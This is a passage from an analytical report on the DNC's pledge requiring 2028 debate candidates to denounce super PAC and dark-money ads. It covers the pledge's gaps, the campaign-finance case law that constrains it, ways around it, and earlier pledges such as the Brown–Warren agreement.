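The DNC hasn't published a standard of proof either. If it accepts a screenshot as evidence, it could order candidates to denounce a group that didn't pay for the ad, and then exclude a candidate who correctly refused. If it requires an FEC filing that names the buyer, it will miss some covered ads, because an online ad that praises a candidate without asking for votes may never appear in such a filing. The DNC will also have to decide how much evidence it needs before it disbelieves a campaign that denies requesting a party ad.

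The DNC hasn't named the people who will rule on complaints. In its announcement, it named the leaders of the Debate Planning Committee but didn't say whether that committee will judge compliance. The members include former advisers and staff from the 2020 campaigns of Biden, Sanders, Warren and Amy Klobuchar, as well as people who worked on Kamala Harris's campaigns. If the committee does decide complaints and one of those politicians runs, a member could be ruling on a former employer. A biased ruling could unfairly exclude a rival or excuse a violation by the former employer, and even a fair ruling could be suspected of bias.

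The rule page also doesn't mention appeals. A candidate who believes that an ad falls outside the pledge can complete the statement anyway or risk missing the debate. Since the statement is easy to complete, most would probably do so under protest, so mistaken rulings should lead to unnecessary denunciations more often than to wrongful exclusions. A campaign would have much more reason to fight a mistaken ruling that required a refund, such as an order to unwind a $3 million agreement, but winning an appeal after the debate would be of little use. Without appeals, a campaign also has no remedy if the DNC rejects its valid report, and the candidate who should have denounced the ad never has to.

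The page also omits the wording of the denunciation and how candidates must deliver it. A form that appears only on the tracker would reach far fewer people than a video in the candidate's own voice. It is unclear whether candidates may add their own remarks. If they may, a candidate could make the required statement and then undo its effect by thanking all her supporters at a rally, including those she has just disowned. But a ban on additions may lead the DNC to exclude someone over a harmless sentence of explanation.

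The rule page describes no way for the DNC to open a case without a complaint from a campaign. Candidates with super PACs behind them might prefer not to report one another's supporters. That truce would be hard to keep in a large field, because a single candidate without such support could report everyone else's with nothing to lose. An ad is more likely to go unreported if it is small or supports a candidate with little chance of winning. Rivals may not notice a mailing to a few thousand voters, and they may not bother to report an ad for someone polling at 1%. A candidate wouldn't be in breach over an unreported ad, because the duty to denounce it begins only when the DNC gives notice.

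## Why the pledge cannot stop outside spending

The DNC concedes on its rule page that it "does not have the legal authority to ban super PACs or dark money groups". Martin acknowledged the same limit when he called the pledge "imperfect", as Quarshie reported. A party can set conditions for its own candidates and events, but not for outside groups. Congress can regulate those groups, but since 1976 the courts have held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars it from capping their independent spending.

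### The rulings that freed independent spending

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress capped the money people could give to candidates and limited independent spending in a candidate's favour to $1,000 a year per candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions but struck down the cap on independent spending.

The Court saw a spending cap as a direct limit on speech, because reaching a large audience nearly always costs money. A cap on gifts seemed milder, since a donor shows support for a candidate by giving at all and a larger gift adds little to the message. The Court accepted only the prevention of corruption, or the appearance of it, as a strong enough reason to justify limits. It rejected restricting some people's speech to give others more of a say. A large gift to a candidate could plainly buy a favour, but an ad that its buyer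 hadn't arranged with the candidate seemed much less useful for that, because the candidate couldn't control it and it might even backfire.

*Buckley* treated spending that a group coordinated with a candidate as a contribution, so contribution limits still applied to it. Those limits are low. In 2025–2026, a person could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and all the state contests in a presidential primary count as one election. The FEC adjusts the figure for inflation every two years.

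A separate law banned corporations and unions from spending their own funds on election ads. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, challenged the ban because it wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential primaries. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending by five votes to four. The majority held that speech is still protected when the speaker is a corporation. It also held that independent spending doesn't corrupt candidates or appear to, so preventing corruption, the one accepted reason for a limit, couldn't justify the ban. The same reasoning ended the ban for unions. The Court left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules.

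*Citizens United* dealt with spending and left in place a federal cap of $5,000 a year on gifts to political committees. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to run only independent ads, challenged that cap. In March 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled unanimously for the group in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending can't corrupt, gifts that pay for it can't either, so the government has no valid reason to cap them. The case concerned gifts from individuals, but the FEC soon let such groups take corporate and union money too. These groups became known as super PACs. The government never asked the Supreme Court to review the decision on the caps, so the justices have never ruled directly on whether Congress may limit gifts to super PACs.

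Suppose a donor wants to spend $10 million to get Senator Brandt nominated. Under the 2025–2026 limits, he could give her campaign $3,500 for the primary. *Buckley* lets him spend the rest on his own ads, and *SpeechNow* lets him give it to a super PAC. Under *Citizens United*, his company could also do either. The pledge doesn't change how much he or his company can legally give or spend.

### What a denunciation does to a group's independence

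All of this depends on keeping the group's spending separate from the campaign. The FEC applies a test with three parts, and an ad counts as coordinated only if it meets all of them:

- **Payment:** someone other than the campaign paid for the ad.
- **Content:** the ad is of a type that the rules list. The list includes ads that expressly urge a vote and ads that reuse the campaign's own material. It also includes most paid ads that name a presidential candidate and run in a state during the 120 days before its primary.
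- **Conduct:** the group and the campaign had a listed kind of contact. For example, the campaign requested or suggested the ad, took a material part in decisions about it or discussed its own plans with the group in substance. Information that passes through a shared consultant or a recent former employee can count too.

Denouncing an ad doesn't affect whether it was coordinated under this test. If Brandt's campaign manager plans a television ad with a super PAC on Monday, they have coordinated it, even if Brandt denounces the group on Friday. Praising an ad after it has run doesn't make it coordinated either. Federal law already requires independent groups to state in their ads that no candidate authorised them. A denunciation adds that the candidate disapproves, but it isn't evidence of what the campaign and the group said to each other beforehand. It would probably carry little weight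 in an FEC case, since the DNC supplies the wording and the candidate has to use it to get into a debate.

A denunciation doesn't bind the outside group either, because the group has signed nothing and no law requires it to stop when a candidate objects. It might stop anyway to avoid embarrassing a candidate it supports. But its staff will know that the DNC required the denunciation, so they can reasonably guess that the candidate still welcomes the help.

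The campaign would take a legal risk if an aide confirmed that guess by telling the super PAC to ignore the denunciation. That could count as a request for more ads, and the next ad could become an illegal contribution. The campaign is safer saying nothing to the super PAC, which can infer nearly as much from the silence.

### Redboxing and the FEC's missing quorum

Campaigns can send requests to outside groups without contacting them privately, through a practice called redboxing. The campaign creates a public web page with the message it wants those groups to use, often inside a red border. The text tends to follow a code in which "voters need to see" suggests television, "read" suggests mail, and "see on the go" suggests online ads. A friendly super PAC can copy the message and run it.

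A campaign can publicly signal which ads it wants from outside groups without meeting the conduct part of the FEC's coordination test. The FEC doesn't treat an appeal to the general public as a request to a particular group, and information from a public source generally doesn't count as one of the other forms of contact either. In February 2020, a strategist for Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign posted on Twitter that viewers in Nevada needed to see Buttigieg's military experience on the air before the state's caucuses. VoteVets, an outside group that supported Buttigieg, then ran an ad there about his service. A watchdog group complained to the FEC, which dismissed the complaint.

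The pledge may discourage redboxing. The longtime Democratic operative who spoke to Greenwood predicted that it "probably isn't going to fly like it has been". The pledge bans campaigns from asking super PACs or 501(c)(4)s to spend on their behalf, as Zhang reported, and the DNC doesn't have to adopt the FEC's lenient reading of what counts as asking. A rival could also easily prove a red box existed with a screenshot. But the DNC hasn't specified whether a public hint breaks the ban. The only remedy its rule page lists for an outside group's ad is a denunciation, so a candidate might be able to post the script for an ad, disown the ad once it ran and stay in the debates.

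The FEC currently can't penalise even blatant coordination. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement actions, issue advisory opinions or hold meetings. On 7 December 2026 it had two, both Democrats, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). It had lacked a quorum since spring 2025, the longest gap in its history, and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. Staff were still publishing campaigns' spending reports and flagging missing data.

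Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and thought their confirmation likely. Their confirmation would bring the FEC to four members, two Democrats and two Republicans. Any enforcement action needs four votes, so all four members would have to agree every time. The agency already had a reputation for partisan deadlock when it had more members, and the nominations came out of committee on a party-line vote.

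Even a functioning FEC would probably be too slow for a primary. Its cases often take years, so a campaign that coordinated with a super PAC in January 2028 could expect a ruling well after the nomination. The DNC designed its own procedure to work between debates. In practice, that procedure may be the only check on campaigns' dealings with these groups during the race, which is a better argument for the pledge than the denunciations are.

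### How far a party's power over its debates extends

The First Amendment rulings don't stop the DNC from setting conditions for its debates, because they restrict the government and the DNC is a private association. The legal memo *Constitutionality of State Party Actions to Induce Primary Candidates* (Sandler and Prasad, 2026) develops this argument. Joe Sandler is a former DNC general counsel. The memo is about state parties and the People's Pledge, a voluntary agreement that usually includes a financial penalty, but most of its reasoning also applies to the DNC.

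The argument starts from the rule that a private body has to respect the First Amendment only when it does a job that has traditionally belonged exclusively to the state. Parties are private associations with their own free-speech and association rights. Hosting a debate isn't a traditional state function, so a party may limit its debates to candidates who adopt a pledge. By the same logic, Sandler and Prasad say, a party could withhold its endorsement or the valuable data it has added to the public voter file. But they say a state party may not make the pledge a condition of getting on the primary ballot where it controls access and candidates have no other way on.

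The case law on debates supports Sandler and Prasad. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed very few traditional state functions, including running elections but not operating a public-access television channel. Sandler and Prasad also cite *Johnson v. Commission on Presidential Debates* (2016), in which a federal court dismissed a First Amendment challenge by third-party candidates left out of the general election debates. The commission differs from a party because it is a nonprofit that doesn't nominate anyone, but a party's position should be stronger, since it also has a right to decide how it picks its nominee. In *Democratic Party v. Wisconsin ex rel. La Follette* (1981), which the memo also cites, the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin couldn't force the national party to seat delegates chosen in a way that broke party rules.

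*LaRouche v. Fowler* (1998), which the memo doesn't cite, is an even closer precedent. In 1996 the DNC's chair told state parties to disregard votes for Lyndon LaRouche, a fringe candidate whom he didn't consider a genuine Democrat. LaRouche won enough votes in some places to claim delegates and sued when he didn't get them. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected his constitutional claims. If a party can refuse a candidate delegates, it can probably refuse him a place in a debate too.

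The most awkward precedent is *Terry v. Adams* (1953), which the memo also leaves out. A private club in a Texas county held a whites-only vote before each official Democratic primary, and the winners almost always took office. The Supreme Court found the vote unconstitutional even though the state had no part in it. A presidential candidate excluded from the debates could argue that they also decide the race before voting starts. That argument would probably fail because a debate doesn't choose anyone, the candidate would still be on the ballot, and *Terry* was about Black citizens being kept from casting a vote that counted.

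Sandler and Prasad's memo is less convincing about the ballot itself. They show that a party often acts for the state when it controls ballot access, and conclude that requiring a pledge would be unconstitutional. But a party that acts for the state can still win in court. In *Duke v. Massey* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, from Georgia's 1992 Republican presidential primary ballot, even though a state law had given party leaders the power to exclude him. The court gave great weight to the party's right not to associate with Duke. A pledge requirement would also force candidates to say something, so Sandler and Prasad are probably right that it would be unconstitutional, but this doesn't follow from the party's role in ballot access as automatically as they suggest.

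A candidate who refuses the DNC's pledge can still appear on primary ballots and win delegates. The legal risk would rise sharply if the DNC told state parties to keep such a candidate off the ballot.

Federal campaign finance law sets a separate limit, mainly on the television networks and other media companies that stage the debates. A corporation may not give a federal candidate anything of value, and free airtime is valuable. FEC rules exempt debates if at least two candidates take part, the format doesn't favour one of them and the organiser picks participants by objective criteria set in advance.

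The requirement to sign the pledge should pass easily. The DNC announced it more than six months before the first debate, and anyone can check whether a candidate has signed. Excluding a candidate over a disputed ruling is easier to challenge. If the DNC decided that an ad about insulin prices "promoted" Brandt's candidacy, and she lost her place because she disagreed, she could argue that the criterion depended on opinion. She would have to take that complaint to the FEC.

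State-owned broadcasters are another exception. The Supreme Court held in *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998) that the First Amendment lets a state-owned station exclude candidates from a debate on reasonable grounds, but not because of their views. If such a station helped choose the participants in a DNC debate, an excluded candidate could claim it had punished him for refusing to condemn a group he agreed with. The DNC can avoid the problem by choosing private partners.

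### The free-association objection

Lauer (2026) argues in *Can Democrats stop 'dark money' by denouncing it?* that the pledge threatens free association and fails to stop independent spending. She leads People United for Privacy, which defends the right to support nonprofits anonymously. The Supreme Court acted on a similar concern about free association in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists because exposure could endanger members' jobs or safety.

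The objection is weak as a legal claim against the DNC. The pledge is a private organization's rule, and it doesn't require any group to reveal a donor or stop speaking. The DNC also has freedom of association, which includes deciding whom to put on its stage. A court that ordered it to admit candidates who rejected its terms would restrict that freedom.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness. Some well-known membership organisations are 501(c)(4)s, including the Sierra Club and the Planned Parenthood Action Fund. If one of them bought online ads for Brandt and a rival reported it, she would have to denounce its spending in the same statement she would use for a group with one anonymous donor. Members who had given $25 each might fairly wonder what they had done wrong. The DNC could have reduced this problem by exempting groups that raise most of their money in small donations,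 though it would then have had to check their accounts.

### The routes round the pledge

The pledge's exemptions leave several ways to help a candidate without triggering a denunciation. A donor who would have given $5 million to a super PAC could instead buy the same ads through an LLC or in his own name, which is probably the easiest way.

Using an LLC may not get around the pledge, because an LLC that exists only to buy ads for Brandt would probably have to register as a federal political committee, just like a state PAC devoted to presidential ads. If it registered and kept raising unlimited money, it would fit the DNC's definition of a super PAC. But the FEC can't order anyone to register while it has no quorum. The DNC would therefore have to decide for itself whether the LLC was a super PAC, and it hasn't announced whether it will look beyond how a group is registered. A rich individual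 who buys the ads himself avoids this problem but has to put his name on them.

#### Field operations

Super PACs can also move money from ads into canvassing. The main model is Never Back Down's field operation for DeSantis in Iowa. DeSantis's former state political committee in Florida gave the super PAC $82.5 million. FEC guidance from 2011 lets candidates appear at super PAC fundraisers as long as they don't ask for unlimited gifts themselves, which helps explain why DeSantis could so often be Never Back Down's "special guest".

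The rules loosened after DeSantis left the race. In March 2024, the FEC advised a Texas group that it could plan door-to-door canvassing with federal candidates. The content part of the coordination test mainly covers mass advertising, and the FEC decided that canvassers' scripts and leaflets fell outside it. Elon Musk's America PAC ran a large canvassing operation for Donald Trump that autumn. A super PAC in the 2028 primary could therefore share lists of target voters with a campaign and agree on which neighbourhoods each would canvass, though the two could not lawfully plan a television ad together.

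The pledge might stop some of this because it bans campaigns from asking outside groups to spend. If the ban applies to all spending, a campaign that invited a super PAC to run its canvassing would break the pledge while obeying federal law. If the ban covers only the five advertising media, as the duty to denounce does, the campaign would not break it. The DNC's rule page doesn't make clear which reading is correct, and this may be the pledge's most useful ambiguity for a well-funded candidate.

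But canvassing can't fully replace ads. It is slow, needs many trained people, and can't introduce an unknown governor to the whole country in a week. Never Back Down's candidate, DeSantis, finished about 30 points behind Trump in Iowa and dropped out six days later. Trump was an unusually strong opponent, so this doesn't prove that the model can't work, but donors may hesitate to pay for it again.

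#### New names

Donors can also keep starting new super PACs. HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026) describes "pop-up" super PACs, which form weeks or days before an election and spend millions before voters can find out who is paying. They appeared in races in Illinois, Texas and New Jersey in the 2026 cycle. Republicans have repeatedly used such groups, under progressive-sounding names, to promote Democrats they expected to beat in November.

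The candidate must issue a separate statement denouncing each group, so the duty still applies when a donor uses a new name. But the new name makes the donor harder to recognize, and running the first ad just after a reporting deadline delays disclosure. Voters who remember that Brandt disowned "Forward Together" may not connect it with "Families for Tomorrow", which has the same donors and staff. Two Democrats in Congress introduced a bill against pop-up groups in June 2026, but the pledge has no rule specifically about them.

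#### Spending on regardless

A super PAC can also ignore the pledge, run its ads and accept the candidate's denunciation. For a well-funded group, this may well be the best choice. The other routes involve a less suitable medium, a risky legal form or a new set of accounts, while this one requires only a single statement from the candidate, which every rival with outside support will probably have to make too. Donors who worry about appearances may prefer one of the other routes. The operative who spoke to Greenwood expected the pledge to "put up some new hurdles" and make campaigns and super PACs more creative, but saw no chance that it would remove super PACs from the primary altogether.

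### What could limit the money

Congress could do some of what the DNC can't. Disclosure is the surest option, since the Supreme Court upheld it by a wide margin in *Citizens United*. The DISCLOSE Act would reveal the sources of dark money in elections. Moore notes that House Democrats passed it in 2021 and that Senate Republicans have blocked it with filibusters. In its August 2025 resolution, the DNC also told its reform panel to list bills for the party to endorse.

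Other Democrats want to limit the money itself. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Representative Summer Lee leads an Abolish Super PACs Act and that the Congressional Progressive Caucus has made limits on gifts to super PACs one of its legislative priorities. Courts would almost certainly block such a limit under *SpeechNow* unless the Supreme Court rejected that decision. A cap on independent spending would conflict with *Buckley*.

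Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so their bills are more likely to come to a vote than they have been in years. But a bill would still have to get past a Senate filibuster and President Trump's veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A new law before the 2028 primary therefore looks unlikely.

A constitutional amendment could overturn all three rulings. The New Democrat Coalition's *NDC Anti-Corruption Agenda* supports an amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, so the idea appeals to the party's moderates in the House as well as its left. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and approval from 38 states. Many of those states would have to be Republican, and ratification won't happen in time for 2028 either.

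#### The Maine case

The remaining possibility is a court ruling that upholds caps on gifts to super PACs. In November 2024, Maine's voters approved, with 74.9% in favour, a ballot initiative that caps such gifts at $5,000 a year. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, developed the theory behind it and defends it in *If not now, when?* (Lessig, 2026). His organisation, Equal Citizens (2025), says the initiative also requires super PACs to disclose the total they receive from each donor.

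Two super PACs and their founder sued. On 15 July 2025, a federal magistrate judge blocked the initiative, holding that *Citizens United* rules out such caps (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, 2025). Maine's officials and the initiative's supporters appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The court heard arguments on 29 July 2026 (Miller, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

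Lessig thinks the court in *SpeechNow* misread *Citizens United*. On his account, the Supreme Court was discussing the relationship between a candidate and the group that runs the ads, which can't easily become corrupt as long as the coordination rules keep the two apart. But *SpeechNow* concerned donors, and the coordination rules don't keep donors and candidates apart. A donor could promise a senator $10 million for a super PAC supporting her in return for a vote. That deal would be corrupt even if the super PAC then spent the money independently, without ever speaking to her.

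This is a good argument, though Lessig slightly overstates it when he writes that nothing in federal law stops donors from coordinating with candidates. Bribery is a crime whoever receives the money, and candidates may not ask donors for unlimited gifts to a super PAC. Still, bribery was already illegal in 1976 when *Buckley* upheld caps on gifts to candidates, partly because bribery laws catch only the most blatant deals. In 2015 prosecutors treated a super PAC gift as a possible bribe when they charged Senator Bob Menendez with doing favours for a donor who had given $600,000 to a Democratic super PAC. The judge let the charge go to trial, which would make little sense if such gifts could never corrupt anyone. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the judge later acquitted Menendez on the counts about political gifts.

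Precedent is against Lessig. By his own count, five other federal appeals courts followed *SpeechNow* within three years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has filed a brief urging the First Circuit to do the same. One of its lawyers, Andrew G. Woodson, is apparently the Andrew Woodson whom Trump has since nominated to the FEC.

The Supreme Court's current majority also looks unsympathetic to limits. In June 2026, the Court voted 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC* to overturn a 2001 precedent on party spending. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026) describes the ruling as further evidence that the Court is willing to strike down campaign finance restrictions. The ruling did leave the limits on gifts from individuals and PACs in place, as Ballard Spahr (2026) points out. Maine's cap is also a limit on gifts, so Lessig has an argument, but a victory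 in the Supreme Court still seems improbable.

A victory in the First Circuit alone wouldn't affect the presidential primary much. It would let Maine enforce its cap in state elections, while the FEC would continue to follow *SpeechNow* in federal ones. It would matter mainly because it would create a conflict among the appeals courts, which the Maine Policy Institute thinks could force the Supreme Court to consider the issue. Even if the First Circuit ruled in early 2027, a Supreme Court decision would probably not come before the first half of 2028, when most or all of the DNC's debates will be over.

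If the Court upheld such caps, Congress might not need to pass a new law. The federal limit of $5,000 a year on gifts to a political committee is still in the statute, and the FEC could presumably start applying it to super PACs. That would shrink super PACs far more than any denunciation would. But a billionaire could still buy ads in his own name, because *Buckley* protects that spending, and the pledge as written wouldn't require anyone to denounce those ads.

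## What earlier pledges against outside money achieved

The People's Pledge is the best-known attempt to keep outside groups out of a race by agreement. Senator Scott Brown, a Republican, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, signed it in January 2012 while competing for a Massachusetts Senate seat. Unlike the DNC's pledge, it made candidates pay when an outside group helped them.

### The agreement between Brown and Warren

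If an outside group ran an ad that supported Brown or attacked Warren, Brown's campaign had to give half the cost of the ad to a charity of Warren's choice. Warren's campaign had to do the same, for a charity of Brown's choice, if an ad supported her or attacked him. Either campaign had three days to pay once it knew who had bought the ad and for how much.

Sitaraman (2014), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, explains why the pledge could work without binding the outside groups. He was Warren's policy director during the campaign, so he isn't a neutral observer. Campaigns generally prefer a dollar of their own to one that a group spends for them, because they know their own strategy and the group doesn't. A group that bought ads for Brown would reduce his campaign's own funds, the money he valued most. In a joint letter published by the political blog Blue Mass Group (2012), the candidates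 warned outside groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help." They also asked television and radio stations to reject the groups' ads.

The penalty was only half the cost of an ad, so a candidate could still gain from outside spending. In Sitaraman's example, a campaign has $2 million for television and a group spends another $1 million on its behalf. The campaign pays $500,000 to charity and has $1.5 million left, so voters see $2.5 million of ads for the candidate instead of $2 million. A 100% penalty would remove the gain, but it would also make it easier for a hostile group to bankrupt a candidate by running ads in the candidate's favor.

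An outside group could run a "sham ad", which appears to support a candidate but is meant to do harm. Sitaraman imagines a group called Businessmen Supporting Scott Brown that thanks him for voting against equal pay legislation. The ad would have lost Brown votes in Massachusetts, and he would have had to pay half its cost. The agreement committed both candidates to close such loopholes as they arose but didn't specify how.

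Brown paid twice under the agreement. In March 2012 a small group, the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality, ran online ads for him. He owed nearly $337 and gave $1,000, according to the Associated Press' *Brown Agrees To Donate $1K To Autism Over PAC Ad* (2012). Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, ran ads urging voters to contact him about subsidies for oil companies. His campaign argued that the agreement didn't cover issue ads, but Brown paid and accepted that they would count from then on. Sitaraman thinks the agreement already covered them, since it applied to any ad that promoted or supported a candidate.

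Bierman (2012), in *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*, puts the second payment at $34,545, while ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012) reports a cheque for $35,545. The difference is exactly $1,000, so the larger figure may include the first payment.

Warren never had to pay, and the two groups that helped Brown bought only about $70,000 of ads between them. Party officials told Bierman that before the agreement, groups had spent about $3 million on ads against Brown and more than $1.6 million against Warren. This drop is the best evidence that the agreement worked, because it happened within a single race and began when the candidates signed. Some groups also said they were holding back because of the agreement. The League of Conservation Voters, which had spent about $2 million attacking Brown, told Bierman it had no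 intention of breaking the pledge unless the other side did first.

### The Common Cause study

Common Cause Massachusetts, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, compared the race with three other competitive Senate races in 2012 whose candidates had signed nothing. Valley Advocate gives the results by state:

| | Massachusetts | Ohio | Virginia | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
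| Outside groups' share of all spending | 9% | 47% | 62% | 64% |
| Spending from undisclosed donors | $3.3 million | $14.1 million | $19.8 million | $13.6 million |

Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* also reports that 36% of television ads in Massachusetts were negative, compared with an average of 84% in the other three states. Miller (2013) reported in *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending* that no outside group bought television ads in Massachusetts after the candidates signed.

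The differences are large, but four races can't show how much of them the agreement caused. Unlike Massachusetts, Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin were swing states in that year's presidential election, which may have drawn more outside money to them anyway. Brown and Warren were also exceptionally good fundraisers. They spent about $82 million between them, and outside groups spent about $8 million. In the other three states, outside groups spent an average of $45 million. If they had spent that much in Massachusetts, their share of the spending would have been about 35%, still well below their share in any of the other states. A good part of the gap therefore comes from how much the candidates themselves spent.

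Even that calculation may understate the agreement's effect, because the agreement itself may have helped the candidates raise so much. Bierman notes that donors who wanted to influence the race on television could do so only by giving to a campaign. It is unclear whether the $8 million includes the issue ads from before January 2012, which groups generally didn't have to report to the FEC. Adding $4.6 million for them would raise the outside share only to about 13%.

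The study is a weaker guide to other races. Brown and Warren signed because each had enough money to do without outside help and reason to fear the other's supporters. Liberal groups had made defeating Brown a priority, and Warren risked having Wall Street's allies define her before she had introduced herself to voters. Their race might have been less negative than most even without an agreement, though it's hard to believe the outside groups would have stayed off television.

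Some of the money moved to forms of campaigning that the agreement didn't cover, which included mail, canvassing and robocalls. Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) associated with the Republican strategist Karl Rove, had spent $1.12 million on ads against Warren by December 2011. It later switched to robocalls and had spent $215,875 attacking her by the time Dooling covered the race for PR Watch. A hostile column in The Patriot Post (2013) cited a "blizzard of attack mailings" reported by the *Boston Globe* three weeks before the election. The column is right that the agreement didn't keep the race clean. But the robocalls cost much less than the television ads they replaced, so not all of the money moved from one medium to another.

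### Who signed afterwards and who refused

In early 2013 Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, Democratic congressmen competing for the other Massachusetts Senate seat, signed a similar agreement with the same 50% penalty. It also covered direct mail, except mail that organisations such as unions sent to their own members. Robocalls remained exempt, which Common Cause regretted in *Citizens United Snubbed by Renewed Peoples Pledge*.

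The results were less impressive this time. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, counted nearly $1.3 million of outside spending before the primary was over. This spending may have complied with the agreement, since groups could still pay for canvassing and phone calls. Outside groups can therefore remain active even when nobody breaks an agreement.

Markey won and asked his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, to sign the pledge for the general election. Gomez refused, saying the only pledge he would take was the one to defend the Constitution. He also had a practical reason to refuse. GBH (2013) observed that signing might have cost Brown his seat the year before, and Gomez was a newcomer facing a congressman who had served more than 30 years. Outside groups then paid for a wave of negative ads, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* contrasted with the truce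 of 2012. Brown apparently drew the same lesson. When he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, he rejected the kind of agreement he had once championed, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*.

Refusals were much more common than agreements. In New Jersey's 2013 Democratic Senate primary, Frank Pallone asked his three opponents to sign and none did. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counted proposals in 18 races that year, up from two in 2012. Candidates in Rhode Island's Democratic primary for governor did sign. But according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014), candidates proposed the idea as often to provoke an opponent as to keep outside money out. Wachob's *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (2015) found that by the summer of 2015, Brown and Warren's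 race was still the only congressional general election in which both candidates had signed. Wachob wrote for a group that opposes limits on political spending, but his count drew on a tracker maintained by the pledge's supporters.

Sitaraman's analysis explains why. A candidate who expects less outside help than the opponent has a reason to propose the agreement, and the opponent has the same reason to refuse it. Both will sign only if each thinks the other would gain more from outside groups, or if refusing would look bad enough to outweigh the lost help. Public Citizen claims an almost perfect record for agreements that both candidates signed. That may well be accurate, but it covers only the few races in which both sides wanted the outside groups gone.

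Primaries with many candidates pose another problem, because an attack on one candidate may help all the others. Five Democrats faced this in 2013 when they signed an agreement for the primary in Massachusetts's Fifth Congressional District. If a group that had endorsed one of them attacked another, the endorsed candidate had to pay. If the group had endorsed nobody, the candidates who benefited only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours, with a statement from the attacked candidate.

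Sitaraman thinks this gave groups a strong incentive to attack without endorsing anyone, since the notice cost almost nothing. But he also says it may be the most workable second-best option. If every rival had to pay half the cost of a $500,000 attack, each would owe $250,000, which could drive poorer candidates out of the race. If the rivals split the bill equally, a strong candidate could get the full benefit of the attack while weaker ones paid most of the cost.

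### The 2020 presidential primary

Most of the leading Democrats in the 2020 presidential race said early on that they didn't want help from super PACs. They hadn't signed an agreement with one another, and the only penalty for changing their minds was bad publicity.

Joe Biden was the first to change his position on super PACs. His campaign had rejected them when he entered the race in April 2019. By the end of September he had about $9 million in the bank, against nearly $26 million for Warren, and on 24 October his campaign dropped its opposition. Within days, former aides and allies set up a super PAC called Unite the Country. It spent roughly $10 million supporting him in the primary, when his own campaign could afford few ads.

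Warren held out longer. At a debate on 7 February 2020, she pointed out that every candidate on the stage except her and Amy Klobuchar was either a billionaire or receiving help from groups that could spend without limit. Less than two weeks later, after poor results in Iowa and New Hampshire, a new super PAC called Persist PAC began advertising for her in Nevada. She declined to disown it and said she would gladly give up such help if all the other candidates did. A super PAC for Klobuchar appeared the same month.

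Persist PAC spent about $15 million in roughly two weeks. Nearly all of it came from one donor, Karla Jurvetson, whose role became public only after Warren had left the race on 5 March. Warren still lost, coming third in her own state. Outside money probably wasn't decisive for Biden either, since his recovery began with a large victory in South Carolina. But both candidates dropped their objections to it when they were short of money, and neither seems to have lost much support among voters as a result.

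Bernie Sanders kept to his refusal of super PACs, but he had support from Our Revolution, a 501(c)(4) he had founded. The DNC's pledge would have required him to denounce the group if it had bought ads for him and a rival had reported them. Michael Bloomberg put about $1 billion of his own money into his campaign, which neither the disavowals nor the DNC's pledge would have affected.

Warren's defence was self-serving, but a candidate who alone gives up outside help is indeed at a disadvantage. The DNC's pledge at least applies the same rule to every candidate who wants to debate. The party had already required a pledge in the 2020 race, when candidates had to affirm that they were Democrats. The Nation (2025) noted this when it suggested the People's Pledge as a model for 2028.

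### Arizona's proposal and the 2026 primaries

Arizona Democrats tried to combine a compulsory pledge with a financial penalty. After the state party's June 2025 resolution against big money, a committee drafted a "People's Primary" policy for every Democratic primary in the state, from local races to Congress. Five of the committee's seven members supported the text, which appears in full in the Arizona Democratic Party Ad Hoc Committee's *Amendment*.

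A candidate would have to donate the full amount of any "big money" outside spending on their behalf to a charity. Spending would count as "big money" only if it exceeded $25,000 in a local race or $50,000 in a statewide or federal one, and came from contributions of more than $5,000. A union could therefore spend any amount it raised from its members in small sums. The rule would apply to field operations and events as well as ads. Candidates could give their own campaigns no more than $15,000.

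Five elected trustees would judge complaints, usually within 72 hours. In a race with three or more candidates, they would decide whom an attack was intended to help and could divide the penalty among several beneficiaries. They could also waive the penalty if they thought a group had spent the money to trigger it. A candidate who refused to adopt the pledge would lose access to the party's voter database and events. One who adopted it but didn't pay within 48 hours would be publicly censured, and the party would text Democratic voters about the censure. Penalties for the groups and their consultants would include at least six years without party contracts or joint work with the party.

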